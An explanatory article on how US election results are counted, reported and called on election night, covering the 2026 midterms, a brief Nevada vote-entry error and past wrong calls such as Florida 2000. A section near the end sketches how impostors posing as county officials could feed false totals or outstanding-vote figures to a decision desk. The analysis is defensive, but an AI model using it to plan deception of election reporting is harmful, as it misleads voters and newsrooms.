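# Verifying election-night claims during a burst of AI-generated fakes

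## Who tells the public what happened on election night

In the United States, no public official announces the winner of a national election on election night. Local offices count the ballots and publish running totals, news organisations add up the totals and declare winners, and the states confirm the results some weeks later. What people believe at midnight therefore depends on a few private companies, one non-profit news agency and several thousand local offices. The midterms of 3 November 2026, the elections for Congress held halfway through a president's term, worked this way. A mass release of convincing AI-generated fakes would have to mislead these same organisations.

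### Why a news agency counts the vote

The Constitution gives the states the power to run elections, and most states delegate the work to local governments. Counties run elections in 36 states and share the job with towns and cities in six more, according to *County Election Administration by the Numbers* (Nakintu, 2026), an analysis for the counties' national association. Los Angeles County has nearly 5.9 million registered voters, while Loving County, Texas, has 149. The Federal Election Commission regulates some aspects of federal elections but does not oversee counting or results, as Kinnard explained for the Associated Press (AP).

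The AP began tallying the presidential vote in 1848, the first year every state voted on the same day. Daily newspapers had recently founded the agency to split the cost of gathering distant news. According to National Geographic (2020), it collected returns from 30 states by telegraph, which took three days and cost more than $1,000 in tolls. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle told readers the day after the vote, before that count was finished, that Zachary Taylor was the likely winner. Two habits of modern election nights, naming a probable winner early and finishing the count before naming anyone, therefore date back to 1848.

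No law gave the AP this role, and the broadcasters have not always relied on it. In 1993 six news organisations set up a consortium, Voter News Service, to count votes and survey voters. They disbanded it after failures on election night in 2000 and 2002. The Southeast Missourian's *AP contracted to count votes on election night* reported that the AP then agreed to count for five television networks. The AP and Fox News left the successor consortium, the National Election Pool, in 2017. ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN stayed and took their counts from Edison Research until October 2025, when they signed up for the AP's data for 2026 and 2028.

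### What each institution vouches for

Election officials vouch for how many people voted and whom they voted for. On Election Day in 2024, counties alone coordinated more than 630,000 poll workers at about 78,000 polling places. Everyone else on election night works from the totals those officials release.

The Associated Press (AP) sells a vote count and also makes race calls. A race call is a news organisation's declaration, before officials certify the result, that a candidate has won. The AP planned to send more than 4,000 vote count reporters to county offices and polling places in 2026. A separate Decision Team makes the calls and covers about 5,000 contested races in a general election. According to the AP's *How we declare winners*, the team calls a race only when the trailing candidates can no longer win, and it ignores other organisations' calls. The AP also says it makes no projections,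 which are statements of the likely winner based on partial data.

Some experts would not accept the distinction between a call and a prediction. Chris Mann, a research director interviewed in *When Will We Know the Results of the Midterm Elections?* (Greene, 2026), described all election-night calls as "predictions by media outlets". That is legally right, since a call binds nobody. But the AP's claim is about its standard of proof, and the next section explains how a call meets that standard.

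The other two big international agencies do less of this. Reuters cites other organisations' calls and makes none of its own. Agence France-Presse (AFP), based in Paris, is relevant here mainly because it runs a large fact-checking service alongside its news wire.

A decision desk is the team of analysts that decides when a news organisation can call a race. The big networks each have one, and each desk applies its own models and judgement to the vote count and to exit polls, which are surveys of people who have voted. From 2018 to 2024, ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC used the National Election Pool's exit poll, while the AP and Fox used a rival survey, AP VoteCast. According to Wikipedia's article *2026 United States elections*, all six now share the Voter Poll by SSRS, a polling firm that bought Edison in 2025. Such a survey can explain a result and sometimes support a projection, but it records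 only what a sample of voters told the pollster and does not count ballots.

Decision Desk HQ, a private election-data firm, is the main alternative to the AP. It says that it gets roughly 80% of all votes from official election websites, through software or staff who watch the pages, and the rest from reporters. Singh (2026), in *How US news organizations will make midterm race calls*, set out for Reuters who would use which supplier. The arrangements for the 2026 midterms, with National Public Radio (NPR) added from Pratz (2026), in *How NPR makes race calls in the 2026 election*, were these:

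| Outlet | Vote count | Who calls the races |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC | AP | Each network's own decision desk |
| Fox News | AP | Its own decision desk, for all statewide races and control of each chamber |
| MS NOW, Wall Street Journal, NPR | AP | AP |
| New York Times | AP, plus its own precinct-level data | AP for most races; its own review in competitive ones |
| NewsNation, the Hill, Newsmax | Decision Desk HQ | Decision Desk HQ |
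| Reuters, Bloomberg | None of their own | Other organisations, which they cite |

Social networks and chatbots now buy from the same two suppliers. X signed up with Decision Desk HQ before the midterms, and the AP agreed in May 2026 to supply vote counts to OpenAI through the 2028 election, according to the announcement in Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026). Someone who asks ChatGPT who is ahead may well get the AP's vote count.

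An error by a shared data supplier can reach every network that uses it. The 2026 midterms were the first elections since 2016 in which all the major broadcast networks used one data vendor, Axios (2025) reported. TheWrap's *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections* carried a statement from David Scott, who runs the AP's elections business, presenting this as a defence against misinformation. He said that news organisations must work together to give voters "one source of accurate and trusted results". Sharing a supplier does mean that viewers no longer see different totals on different channels. But when five decision desks agree on who is leading, their agreement doesn't confirm the lead, because they have all read the same number. Decision Desk HQ gives only a partial outside comparison because, judging from how the data flow, a false total on a county website could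 mislead both suppliers.

Fact-checkers check individual claims; they don't count votes or call races. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, prepared for the midterms by reviewing falsehoods from earlier counts, such as the claim that late-night "ballot dumps" or "suitcases" of ballots prove fraud. PBS News carried its article, *When will we know 2026 midterm election results?* (2026), three days before the vote. Fact-checkers publish explanations with evidence, which usually take longer to produce than the claims they address.

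### From poll closing to certification

On 3 November the first polls closed at 6 p.m. Eastern time, in Indiana and Kentucky. Georgia, South Carolina, Vermont and Virginia followed at 7 p.m., and the rest of the country over the next several hours. A decision desk can call a lopsided race almost immediately, but officials sometimes publish results later. In the March 2026 primary, one North Carolina precinct stayed open an extra hour because of trouble with its electronic poll books, and the state board withheld all of the state's totals until that precinct closed, according to a live report in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

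An **unofficial count** comes next. Counties report totals in batches, at speeds that depend on state law, staffing and the share of ballots cast by mail, which take longer because workers must verify each voter's signature and take the ballot out of its envelope. *When to expect the results of the 2026 election* (Rakich, 2026) uses AP data from 2024 to show that Florida counts quickly, while California still had a large share of ballots outstanding at midday on the Wednesday after Election Day. A candidate can lead at midnight and trail by morning because the midnight count was incomplete, without anything improper having happened.

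**Race calls** supplement the unofficial count, and two careful organisations can make the same call hours apart. ABC projected Democratic control of the House of Representatives at 10:19 p.m. Eastern, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). It counted seats that its analysts thought safe in states with later poll closings. The AP declares control only when it has called 218 individual seats for one party, which it did early on Wednesday, according to News From The States' *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (2026). Both were right, but for well over an hour a viewer could hear on one channel that Democrats had won the House and on another that nobody had yet won it.

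Some races take far longer. The AP called the presidency for Joe Biden four days after Election Day in 2020, and for Donald Trump at 5:34 the next morning in 2024. In 2026 the Democrats reached 258 House seats only on 22 November, when Chuck Hubbard defeated the Republican Virginia Foxx in North Carolina. Colvin and Mascaro (2026), in *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, reported that four House races were still open. Alaska's Senate race was always likely to be slow. The state has some 600,000 registered voters, many in places reachable only by plane or boat, and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Alaska could keep America waiting for results*, described a long grace period for ballots in transit.

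The **certified result** is the only official one. Before certifying, officials reconcile the records in a canvass. The States United Democracy Center's *Election Night Is Not the Finish Line* explains that they may compare the number of voters who checked in with the number of ballots, look into discrepancies and review the precinct returns. They also decide on provisional ballots, which people cast when poll workers cannot immediately confirm their eligibility. Many states add an audit of whether the equipment worked or staff followed procedure. *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026) shows a Pennsylvania official in 2022 rolling ten-sided dice to produce the random number that selected which batches to check. Every state may take up to 30 days to certify.

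Other countries close this gap differently. In Kenya an election commission collects the results, and its chair declares the winner of the presidency within seven days of the vote. Having an official announcer does not prevent disputes. In 2022 the declaration took six days, and four of the seven commissioners disowned it. In the United Kingdom a local official in each constituency, the returning officer, reads out the totals and declares the winner, and that declaration is the official result. The BBC, ITV and Sky share a single exit poll and publish its projection at 10 p.m., when voting ends across the country. Official results follow overnight, seat by seat.

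### Numbers and events

The institutions have to verify claims about numbers, such as who leads, by how much, and who has won. They also have to verify reports of events, such as a candidate conceding, someone opening fire at a polling place, or a worker destroying ballots.

Each vote count comes from a particular county, which can confirm it and will check it again in the canvass within weeks. Anyone can also look up the limits on a count, so a report of a thousand votes from Loving County, Texas, which has far fewer voters than that, is easy to reject. Reports of events can't be checked this way. During the Texas primary in March 2026, a man in camouflage was detained at the hotel where Ken Paxton, then a candidate for the Senate, was holding a party. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's live coverage, *Most polls close in Texas, North Carolina and Arkansas* (2026), a guest described the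 man's rucksack and face covering, but the police and the campaign did not immediately comment. The incident was real, but if someone had circulated a forged police statement in those same minutes, reporters would have had no official version to compare it with.

The AP separates what candidates say about the result from its own declaration of a winner. If a candidate concedes or claims victory before the AP has called the race, the agency reports that as news, makes clear that it has not declared a winner and explains why. A forged concession should therefore not lead to an AP race call by itself, although many people would take it as the result. The "ballot dump" rumour, by contrast, starts from a true number, the jump in the count when a big city reports its mail votes, and attributes it to an event that did not happen.

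### Why the hours before a call are exposed

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. Faking an event convincingly used to require staging a scene or putting a new caption on an old clip, but now someone can do it with a prompt and make many more versions with little extra time or money. This makes a burst possible, in which many false items arrive within a few hours, faster than people can check them one by one. A burst has no fixed size, since ten videos may overwhelm a county clerk's office but hardly trouble a national newsroom.

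The time between poll closing and a call suits this kind of attack because people badly want an answer that nobody has yet, and any partial total seems to support some story. Voting may also still be going on. When ABC projected the House result, polls in California were open for another 41 minutes, so a fake concession or shooting then could have reached people who were still deciding whether to vote. The officials best placed to deny a rumour about their ballots are also busy counting them.

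CBS News' *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026) reported before the vote that experts expected some politicians to call the election rigged that night. News organisations could not count on being believed if they contradicted such claims. In an October poll that Singh cites, more than 60% of Americans had some confidence that the news media would report accurate results, but only 32% had high confidence.

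How long the public is exposed to fakes about the result depends mostly on the margin. On the morning of the 2026 midterms, Johnson and Swift (2026) pointed out in *We may not know the midterm results tonight* that the AP took eight days to call the House in 2022. In 2026 a Democratic sweep settled control of the chamber within hours, which left little time for a fake about who had won it. The 2026 election is therefore limited evidence of how these institutions cope with synthetic media on a close night.

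## How votes become a race call

A race call depends mainly on the leader's margin and the outstanding vote, which is the number of ballots cast but not yet included in the published count. The AP takes the margin from its own vote count but has to estimate the outstanding vote, and in a close race that estimate often determines whether a call is safe.

### From a county office to the feed

In a hypothetical county with 100,000 registered voters, the election office finishes counting a batch of ballots, adds the results to its running total and releases the new figure. News organisations have played no part so far.

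The AP gets vote totals in two ways. A freelance vote count reporter, or stringer, may get a total from the county clerk and phone it in to an AP vote entry centre. Hundreds of vote entry clerks answer these calls and type the tallies into the AP's database (Kinnard and Abedje, 2022, *How the AP counts the votes on election night*). Other clerks watch state and county results pages and copy the figures.

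Entry clerks also make the first check, asking whether the county has had any problems that night and challenging any figure that seems off. Software then compares the entry with other data, including the county's voting history. If the entry shows more votes than the county has registered voters, the software displays an alert on the clerk's screen and calls a supervisor.

In the invented county, that alert would stop a clerk who typed 612,000 instead of 61,200. It would not stop one who typed 16,200, or who gave each candidate the other's votes, because both entries are possible totals. To catch entries that are possible but unlikely, the AP relies on the comparison with past elections and on full-time analysts who search the results for anomalies. Past elections are a poorer guide in an unusual year. *'Oh shit, we won'* (Racker, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Democrat won Nevada's 2nd Congressional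 District, which no Democrat had ever represented and which a Republican had carried by 19 points in 2024. Accurate returns from that district would have looked odd compared with past results.

The totals then go out to customers as a feed of updates, which their software turns into maps and tables. PBS News was a customer in 2026, as in earlier years, according to Zein's *How the Associated Press tracks and calls races on Election Night* (2026).

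Each update gives a new running total, so when a clerk corrects a figure that was too high, anyone watching the feed sees votes disappear. In *The Blue Shift in the 2020 Election*, Curiel, Stewart and Williams collected several thousand snapshots of the presidential totals that the New York Times published from election night until certification. Only 0.014% of the reports, or about one in 7,000, showed fewer votes than the one before. If 5,000 races got 30 updates each (an illustration), that rate would produce about 21 drops. The AP's rate in a midterm may well differ, because the 2020 figures covered only the presidential race and came from the rival count that the networks then used. Curiel and colleagues also thought errors were more likely to come from the supplier's data entry than from the election offices, mainly because the supplier does more of it by hand.

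### The AP's decision rule

The AP's Decision Team includes political reporters, data scientists and opinion researchers, nearly all of them full-time employees. In 2022 about 60 people helped declare winners in more than 7,000 races. *Monitoring the midterms* (PBS News Hour Classroom, 2026) reports that the AP declared winners in more than 11,000 races during the 2026 primaries, before the 5,000 or so contested races that November. The 2022 and 2026 totals may not count the same things.

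Important races get far more attention than the rest. In 2022, race callers in each state did most of the work, and senior editors in Washington gave final approval for president, governor, the Senate and key House seats. David Scott of the AP told Meir (2024) in *How does AP call races?* that every member of the team must agree on the closest contests at the top of the ticket. Presumably only one or two people review the call for a state legislative seat.

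The AP calls a race only when the trailing candidates have no path to victory. Scott described the test as whether anyone behind the leader can catch up, and the team must be certain that no one can. In 2026 he told PBS, "Our certainty is our standard. We're not trying to be first."

The AP also never calls a race before the last polls in it are legally due to close, or without some data from voters. Those data don't have to be counted votes. In a lopsided state, the AP may call a race as soon as polls close, using past results, registration figures, early voting and its survey of voters.

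The first condition concerns the legal closing time, which may come well before the last person votes. *'The worst I've heard'* (Milliken and Neugeboren, 2026) reports that Nevada's last voter on 3 November 2026 cast a ballot just before midnight at a Las Vegas school, five hours after polls closed. The AP's rule as Scott described it would have allowed a call during those five hours, but there was little to base a call on because Nevada's results came in later than any other state's (Beane, *Nevada Secretary of State responds to delay in posting results*). The secretary of state has said that officials will discuss whether to publish results before everyone has voted.

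A trailing candidate can have "no path to victory" even when a comeback is still arithmetically possible. Curiel and colleagues compared the times of the AP's state calls in 2020 with the votes reported by then, and found that most calls came well before the trailing candidate was mathematically eliminated. North Carolina was the notable exception, and the AP was also slow, relative to the votes reported, in Florida and Ohio. Their simple analysis ignored uncertainty about the final totals. Still, it is hard to see how the AP could work otherwise. If news organisations had waited for enough states to certify, the public would have learned on 7 December, instead of 7 November, that Joe Biden had won.

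A call is a judgement about ballots that nobody has counted yet. Curiel and colleagues therefore have a logical point when they describe the 2020 calls as declarations of "likely" winners, a word the AP rejects. The AP stands out for how unlikely a comeback must be before it calls a race. It says it was right in 99.9% of its US calls in 2020, including every presidential and congressional one. At that rate, about five calls in 5,000 races would be wrong, mostly in minor contests if 2020 is any guide.

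### What the trailing candidate needs

The arithmetic behind "can they catch up?" takes one line. Let M be the leader's margin in votes and R the outstanding vote for the two leading candidates. Suppose the trailing candidate wins a share s of those remaining votes. The trailing candidate then gains sR and the leader gains (1 − s)R. To draw level, the trailing candidate must gain M more than the leader does:

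sR − (1 − s)R = M

Solving for s gives the required share:

s = (R + M) / 2R

This equals one half plus M / 2R, so it depends on the margin relative to the ballots still to come. With a margin of 60,000 and 300,000 votes outstanding, the trailing candidate needs 360,000 / 600,000, or 60%. If 500,000 votes are really outstanding, the figure falls to 56%. The table keeps the margin at 60,000 and varies the outstanding vote. All the numbers are illustrative.

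| Votes outstanding (R) | Share the trailing candidate needs |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 53% |
| 500,000 | 56% |
| 300,000 | 60% |
| 200,000 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 80% |
| 60,000 | 100% |
| Fewer than 60,000 | Impossible |

The leader has won by arithmetic alone only in the last row. In every row above it, someone has to decide whether the required share is plausible.

Underestimating R makes the race look safer than it is. In a state where trailing candidates can take 57% of the late vote, a desk that believed 300,000 ballots were left might call a race that it would not call if it knew there were 500,000. A careful desk uses the highest plausible figure for R.

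The AP's election research team therefore has to estimate R, which it does from registration, past turnout and the number of people who have already voted. The number who have already voted is reliable (nearly 40 million Americans by 28 October 2026, Zein reported), but nobody knows in advance how many people will vote on election day or how many mail ballots are still in the post. Scott said that in the tightest races the AP may ask election officials directly how many ballots they have left, if any.

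Some outstanding ballots will not help either candidate, because the voter skipped the race or chose someone else. If that is true of 4% of 300,000 outstanding ballots, 288,000 votes for the two candidates remain, and the share the trailing candidate needs rises from 60% to 60.4%. State runoff rules matter more. Where a state requires a majority, a candidate can be certain of finishing first and still not have won. The AP's researchers track runoff and recount rules for every state.

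### The blue shift

Whether 60% is plausible depends on which ballots remain. Mail voters differ politically from election-day voters, city voters differ from rural voters, and election offices do not count ballots in random order. The best-known result is the blue shift, the tendency of votes counted after election night to favour Democrats. The legal scholar Edward Foley introduced the term, and he and Charles Stewart later traced the shift to late-arriving mail ballots and provisional ballots.

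In Georgia in 2020, the polls closed at 7 p.m., and Biden had 47.1% of the two-party vote in the first hour of reporting. By 11 p.m. the state had reported nearly 3.3 million votes and Biden's share had fallen to 45.0%, which put him about 330,000 votes behind Trump. Georgia's final two-party vote was about 4.9 million, so some 1.6 million votes were still unreported at 11 p.m., and Biden needed about 60% of them to catch up.

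Over the next four hours Georgia added more than 1.4 million votes, of which Biden won 57%. At 3:14 a.m. Trump still led by about 100,000 votes with between 200,000 and 300,000 left to report, so Biden needed roughly 70% of them. The remaining ballots favored him far more than the state as a whole did, and he carried Georgia by fewer than 12,000 votes. Curiel and colleagues used precinct returns to explain why the late ballots were different. Election Day votes appeared almost as soon as polls closed and early in-person votes within about an hour, but absentee ballots came in waves over some twenty hours.

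Decision desks deal with this by splitting the outstanding vote into groups. Suppose again that the margin is 60,000 and 300,000 votes are left. Of those, 200,000 are mail ballots from a large city, where the trailing candidate has been winning 68% of the mail vote, and 100,000 are Election Day ballots from rural counties, where the same candidate has been winning 40%. At those rates, the trailing candidate gets 136,000 plus 40,000 of the remaining votes, or 58.7%, and loses by 8,000. If the candidate wins 71% of the city's mail ballots instead of 68%, the share rises to 60.7% and the candidate wins by 4,000. No careful desk would call the race when a three-point change in one group of ballots could change the winner.

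A desk can't assume that votes counted late will help Democrats. In 2020, the national count shifted one percentage point towards Biden after the Thursday morning following Election Day, almost the same as the shift towards Hillary Clinton in 2016. But the 2020 shift ranged from 10.3 points towards Biden in Alaska to 3.3 points towards Trump in New Jersey. Four hours after polls closed, the running totals in western states tended to overstate Biden's support, not Trump's. Counties with more mail ballots were slower to report in only about half the states. A desk needs to know the usual reporting patterns of each state, and preferably each county.

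The shift also affects how people interpret the count afterwards. Jim Marchant, the Republican candidate for Nevada secretary of state in 2022, led by about 20,000 votes the day after the election, when the state's most populous counties, which lean Democratic, still had many ballots to count. He lost, and in February 2024 was still citing that lead to imply cheating, according to Gigafact's *Was there widespread cheating in the 2022 election* (2024).

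### The Nevada error of 4 November 2026

In a stranger case four years later, the published count in Nevada really was wrong for a time. In *NO Evidence 90,000 Drop In Votes In Nevada District 2 House Race* (2026), the fact-checking site Lead Stories reconstructed the case from the AP's statement and an interview with the man who noticed it.

At 3:13 a.m. Eastern time, shortly after midnight in Nevada, the AP's totals for the state's 2nd District jumped by about 120,000 votes each for the Democrat, Teresa Benitez-Thompson, and the Republican, David Flippo. Both totals stayed the same until 3:28, when they fell. The AP told Lead Stories that "a vote-entry error" had caused an incorrect total to appear briefly, and that it had quickly found and corrected the error. The last voter in the state had finished only minutes before the jump, so the error probably happened as clerks were entering a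 rush of delayed results.

Accounts differ on how far the vote totals fell. Jeff O'Donnell, who had been recording the feed, posted on X that Benitez-Thompson lost 34,957 votes and Flippo 56,329, or about 91,000 together. That fits the 90,000 in the Lead Stories headline, but the body of the same article puts the drops at about 35,000 for Benitez-Thompson and 21,000 for Flippo, or about 56,000 together.

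O'Donnell's figures are probably right, and the 21,000 seems to be the difference between the two candidates' losses, mistaken for Flippo's own loss. O'Donnell said that Flippo was ahead before the jump and behind after the fall. If both candidates rose by about the same amount, Flippo could have fallen behind only by then losing more votes than Benitez-Thompson did. The Nevada Independent's fact-check, *Did 56,000 votes for a Nevada Republican congressional candidate disappear* (Neugeboren, 2026), also used the larger figure in its headline.

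On those numbers, Benitez-Thompson ended the quarter-hour with about 85,000 more votes than at 3:12, and Flippo with about 64,000 more. This would be expected if a clerk had entered a genuine batch of results wrongly and then replaced it with the correct figures, but that is an inference. In its statement, the AP did not name a county or explain how the wrong total got past the checks.

The AP later called the race for Benitez-Thompson, and Flippo conceded (2 News Nevada, *AP declares Benitez-Thompson winner in Nevada's 2nd Congressional District, Flippo concedes*). The final margin was nearly 19,000 votes.

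O'Donnell, who subscribed to the New York Times's stream of AP vote counts and analysed it for signs of fraud, published the claim on 8 November, four days after the error. The post described the correction as votes "removed" from both candidates and noted that Flippo's net loss, a little over 21,000, was larger than the margin of defeat. It urged people in Nevada to alert Flippo and "start asking hard questions". O'Donnell also showed a chart of the count in an interview with Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer and prominent promoter of stolen-election claims. According to Muth's column *Knock It Off* (2026), Lindell called for a recount of the midterms on 10 November, citing new evidence but not really saying what it was. Muth founded a group that campaigns against Nevada's outdated voter rolls, but the column rejects the claim that Democrats stole the election.

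O'Donnell's comparison with the margin proves nothing, because Flippo's net loss would matter only if the inflated totals at 3:13 had represented real ballots. There is no sign that they did, and O'Donnell acknowledged to Lead Stories having no evidence of fraud. Counties also report their results to the state without going through the AP, so a typing error at the AP can't change the official result. A charge of fraud would need an unexplained drop in the county's or the state's own figures to support it.

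Nevada's secretary of state told Lead Stories that "under no circumstances are votes removed from a candidate's totals". That is too strong as a general statement about elections. Curiel and colleagues found that a state's total can go down when local officials correct their own mistakes.

O'Donnell's other complaint, that the AP owed people an account of "where did the wheel come off?", has more merit. The AP referred Lead Stories to an article Scott had published on 14 October, before the error, which explained that people make mistakes when they collect and count ballots, and that staff almost always catch them within a few minutes. That is no doubt true of most errors, but this one lasted about fifteen minutes, and a general article published beforehand could not explain what went wrong.

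Readers can check the feed against the state's own table, but the state left the district's returns from Lincoln County blank. The district takes in only a tiny part of that county, and Nevada law allows officials to withhold results where ten or fewer people voted, to protect the secrecy of their ballots. Winger (2026), in *Nevada Secretary of State Withholds Election Returns for U.S. House, 2nd District*, traced the blank to the legislature's wish in 2021 to make the districts exactly equal in population. The blank can hide at most ten votes, but it could easily look sinister to someone who already suspected fraud.

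None of this required AI. O'Donnell's chart showed a real change in the feed, so it would have passed an image authenticity test. The AP had a similar problem in 2020, when a brief technical error made Trump votes in Rock County, Wisconsin, appear to become Biden votes. Lead Stories published its Nevada check on 13 November, nine days after the AP had fixed the number and five days after the post.

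### What a fake could reach

The AP calls races using vote totals, estimates and survey answers, which come mostly from county staff, vote count reporters and researchers. A fabricated video of officials destroying ballots does not enter the AP's database, so someone who wanted to corrupt a call would do better to impersonate one of those people. The table is inferred from the AP's description of its process and does not record actual attacks.

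| Input to the call | Effect of a fake video | Opening for an impersonator |
|---|---|---|
| The county's own count | None, though it might disrupt the work | None by phone or email alone |
| The total that reaches the AP | None | Posing as a clerk to a vote count reporter, or as a reporter to the entry centre; copying a county's results page |
| Estimate of the outstanding vote | None | Posing as an official who knows how many ballots are left |
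| Voting history and registration | None | Very little, since researchers assemble these before Election Day |
| Survey of voters | Little | Only by faking answers in large numbers |

Entry checks limit how implausible a false total can be. In the hypothetical county of 100,000 registered voters, a caller could not add 200,000 votes for one candidate. A caller might add 3,000 and go unnoticed for a while, but the county's next update would contradict the figure, and its website might already do so. An impostor would also have to sound like someone the entry clerks or the vote count reporter expected to hear from. The Nevada error is a rough guide to how long a large false total might last, though nobody was trying to hide that error.

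False totals can also distort the estimate of how many votes remain. If a desk calculates the outstanding vote by subtracting the votes counted so far from expected turnout, every false vote makes the remainder look smaller. Suppose the margin is 60,000 and 300,000 votes remain. If someone enters 100,000 false votes, split evenly between the candidates, the margin doesn't change, so the error is easy to miss. But only 200,000 votes now seem to be left, and the trailing candidate appears to need 65% of them instead of 60%.

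Lying directly about the outstanding vote might be the easier attack, because it takes only one false number. If a candidate leads by 60,000 votes with 500,000 ballots left to count, the trailing candidate can still win. If a caller posing as a county official persuaded the desk that only 50,000 remained, a comeback would look impossible. An estimate that far from the research team's own would raise questions, so a false figure could do more harm if it were only somewhat too low. The AP asks officials for this number in the tightest races, where a small error matters most. But because the AP makes the request, staff can call a number they already have, which is much safer than trusting an incoming call.

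A fake video can still disrupt the count. One showing a bomb at a counting centre might force an evacuation and delay the next batch of results for hours, though the totals would still be correct.

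## Why earlier calls went wrong

Wrong race calls are rare. Ted Savaglio, the director of Voter News Service (VNS), the news organisations' old consortium, told Congress that VNS and its predecessor had covered nearly 900 contests from 1990 on and got one wrong before November 2000. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001). Andrew Heyward, the president of CBS News, told the same hearing that the network's method had produced six bad calls in more than 2,000 races since the 1960s. Wrong calls tend to require a very close race and several mistakes at once. Florida had both in 2000, and it is the best-documented case because the networks investigated themselves and Congress then questioned their executives under oath.

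### Calling from surveys

On the night of 2 November 1948 the Chicago Tribune printed "Dewey Defeats Truman" across its front page. Harry Truman beat Thomas Dewey by 303 electoral votes to 189. The paper's typesetters were on strike, and the substitute method of typing the pages and photographing them for the presses forced the first edition to close hours earlier than usual, before much of the country had reported any votes. According to the Tribune's later account, the managing editor trusted Arthur Sears Henning, the paper's veteran Washington correspondent, who had picked the winner in four of the previous five presidential elections.

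Henning's view matched the polls. Gallup's last survey had Dewey five points ahead, though Truman won by more than four, and the pollster Elmo Roper had stopped reporting new figures in September because the race looked settled. But Henning had presumably read the polls, so his view was probably not independent of them, and even the newest poll relied on interviews from October. The Tribune printed about 150,000 copies before the editors changed the headline.

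An exit poll is more recent than that, but it is still a sample. On 29 May 1996 Israelis elected a prime minister directly for the first time. When voting ended at 10 p.m., the television channels' exit polls put Shimon Peres slightly ahead of Benjamin Netanyahu. Many people mistook this for a Peres victory and went to bed, although his lead was smaller than the normal error in such polls. Netanyahu won by 29,457 votes out of nearly three million, or 50.5% to 49.5%, helped by the ballots of soldiers and others voting away from home, which officials counted last. The polls were off by only a point or two.

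The United States had its own exit-poll failure that November. As soon as polls closed in New Hampshire, the networks called the Senate race for the Democrat, Dick Swett, but the Republican, Bob Smith, kept the seat. VNS brought in outside experts, who found no fix that would work across states and elections. For its 2000 team, ABC hired two people who knew the case well. One of them, the political scientist Christopher Achen, worked out a private rule of thumb to avoid a repeat.

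### Florida for Gore

By the evening of 7 November 2000, it was clear that Florida might decide the presidential election between Al Gore, the Democrat, and George W. Bush, the Republican. *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001), published in the American Journalism Review, reconstructs the night. The times below are Eastern and come from that article and the executives' testimony.

| Organisation | Called Florida for Gore | Withdrew the call | Called Florida for Bush |
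|---|---|---|---|
| NBC | 7:49 p.m. | 10:16 p.m. | 2:17 a.m. |
| CBS | 7:50 p.m. | 9:54 p.m. | 2:17 a.m. |
| VNS | 7:52 p.m. | 10:16 p.m. | Never |
| Fox News | 7:52 p.m. | Before 10:16 p.m. | 2:16 a.m. |
| AP | 7:53 p.m. | About 10 p.m. | Never |
| CNN | 7:55 p.m. | Before 10:16 p.m. | 2:18 a.m. |
| ABC | 8:02 p.m. (radio 7:55) | About 10 p.m. | 2:20 a.m. |

The accounts sometimes differ by a few minutes. For example, an AP story from that night, carried by HeraldNet, puts the VNS withdrawal at 10:13. The networks took back the Bush call around 4 a.m.

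The Gore call came from a model that used VNS interviews with 4,356 people leaving 45 polling places, real votes that reporters were phoning in from a sample of 120 of the state's nearly 5,900 precincts, and running totals from the 67 counties. At 7:50 p.m. the model put Gore 5.4 points ahead in a race that was really a tie. The "critical value", which measured the certainty of that lead, was 3.2, above the 2.6 that VNS required for a call. On a normal curve, 2.6 means about a one-in-200 chance of error, and 3.2 means less than one in a thousand.

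CNN later asked three outsiders, the journalism professor Joan Konner, the former newspaper reporter James Risser and the commentator Ben Wattenberg, to find out what had happened (PBS NewsHour, 2001). According to Konner's *The Case for Caution*, the exit poll overstated Gore's vote by 16 points in Tampa and was well off in Miami too. As a safeguard, VNS compared the poll with the real vote in the first precincts to report. But only eight to twelve of the sample precincts had reported by then, and they were not typical. The poll seemed to have understated Gore's support there, so the comparison made everyone more confident.

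VNS also misjudged the absentee vote, the ballots cast by post. It expected these to make up 7.5% of the total and lean 15.3 points more Republican than the election-day vote, but they made up 12% and leaned 23.7 points more Republican. If those points refer to the gap between the candidates, absentee ballots moved the state 2.8 points towards Bush instead of the expected 1.1. The difference accounts for about 1.7 points of Gore's false lead, or about twice as much if the points refer to Bush's share alone.

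The last fault was in the comparison with earlier elections. The model used one past race as its baseline, and the software selected the 1998 election for governor. Savaglio said using the 1996 presidential race instead would have left the estimate too uncertain for a call. ABC concluded it would probably not have made the call if the precinct check, the absentee estimate or the choice of past race had been right. VNS thought none of the faults alone would have caused the error.

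Some of ABC's analysts had doubts at the time. Achen put the chance of a Gore win at about 85%. Kenneth Goldstein also advised against the call, and Paul Freedman thought it was too early. By 8 p.m. every competitor had called Florida for Gore. The head of ABC's decision desk overrode the doubts, and Peter Jennings announced the call at 8:02. Shepard reports that Gore's lead began to shrink within ten minutes.

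A typing error then kept the wrong call on the air. At 9:07 p.m. someone entered 43,023 votes for Gore in Duval County instead of 4,302. Shepard, who had a confidential VNS memo, attributes the error to a VNS operator, while the AP's president, Louis Boccardi, told Congress that county officials had made it. The memo seems the better evidence. Goldstein caught the error because the Republican Senate candidate was gaining in the same batch of Duval votes in which Gore surged, and voters rarely split their tickets like that. VNS corrected the figure at 9:38, and the analysts could then see that Florida was even.

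### Florida for Bush

The second error began in DeLand, Volusia County, in a precinct with 585 registered voters. A voting machine there couldn't send its results by modem, so staff loaded its memory card directly into the county's central computer at 10:02 p.m. Within about fifteen minutes, the county attorney called to report that Gore's total was falling. A printout at 1:24 a.m. identified the precinct. The card had given Gore minus 16,022 votes and Bush 2,813.

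The true result was 193 for Gore and 22 for Bush, according to Meyer's *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*, published in USA Today three weeks later. The card therefore took 16,215 votes from Gore and gave Bush an extra 2,791, a swing of about 19,000, which fits the figure of 20,000 that Boccardi gave Congress. Meyer says 412 people voted in the precinct, and Shepard says 219. Shepard's number must be nearly right, since Meyer's corrected results add up to only 216.

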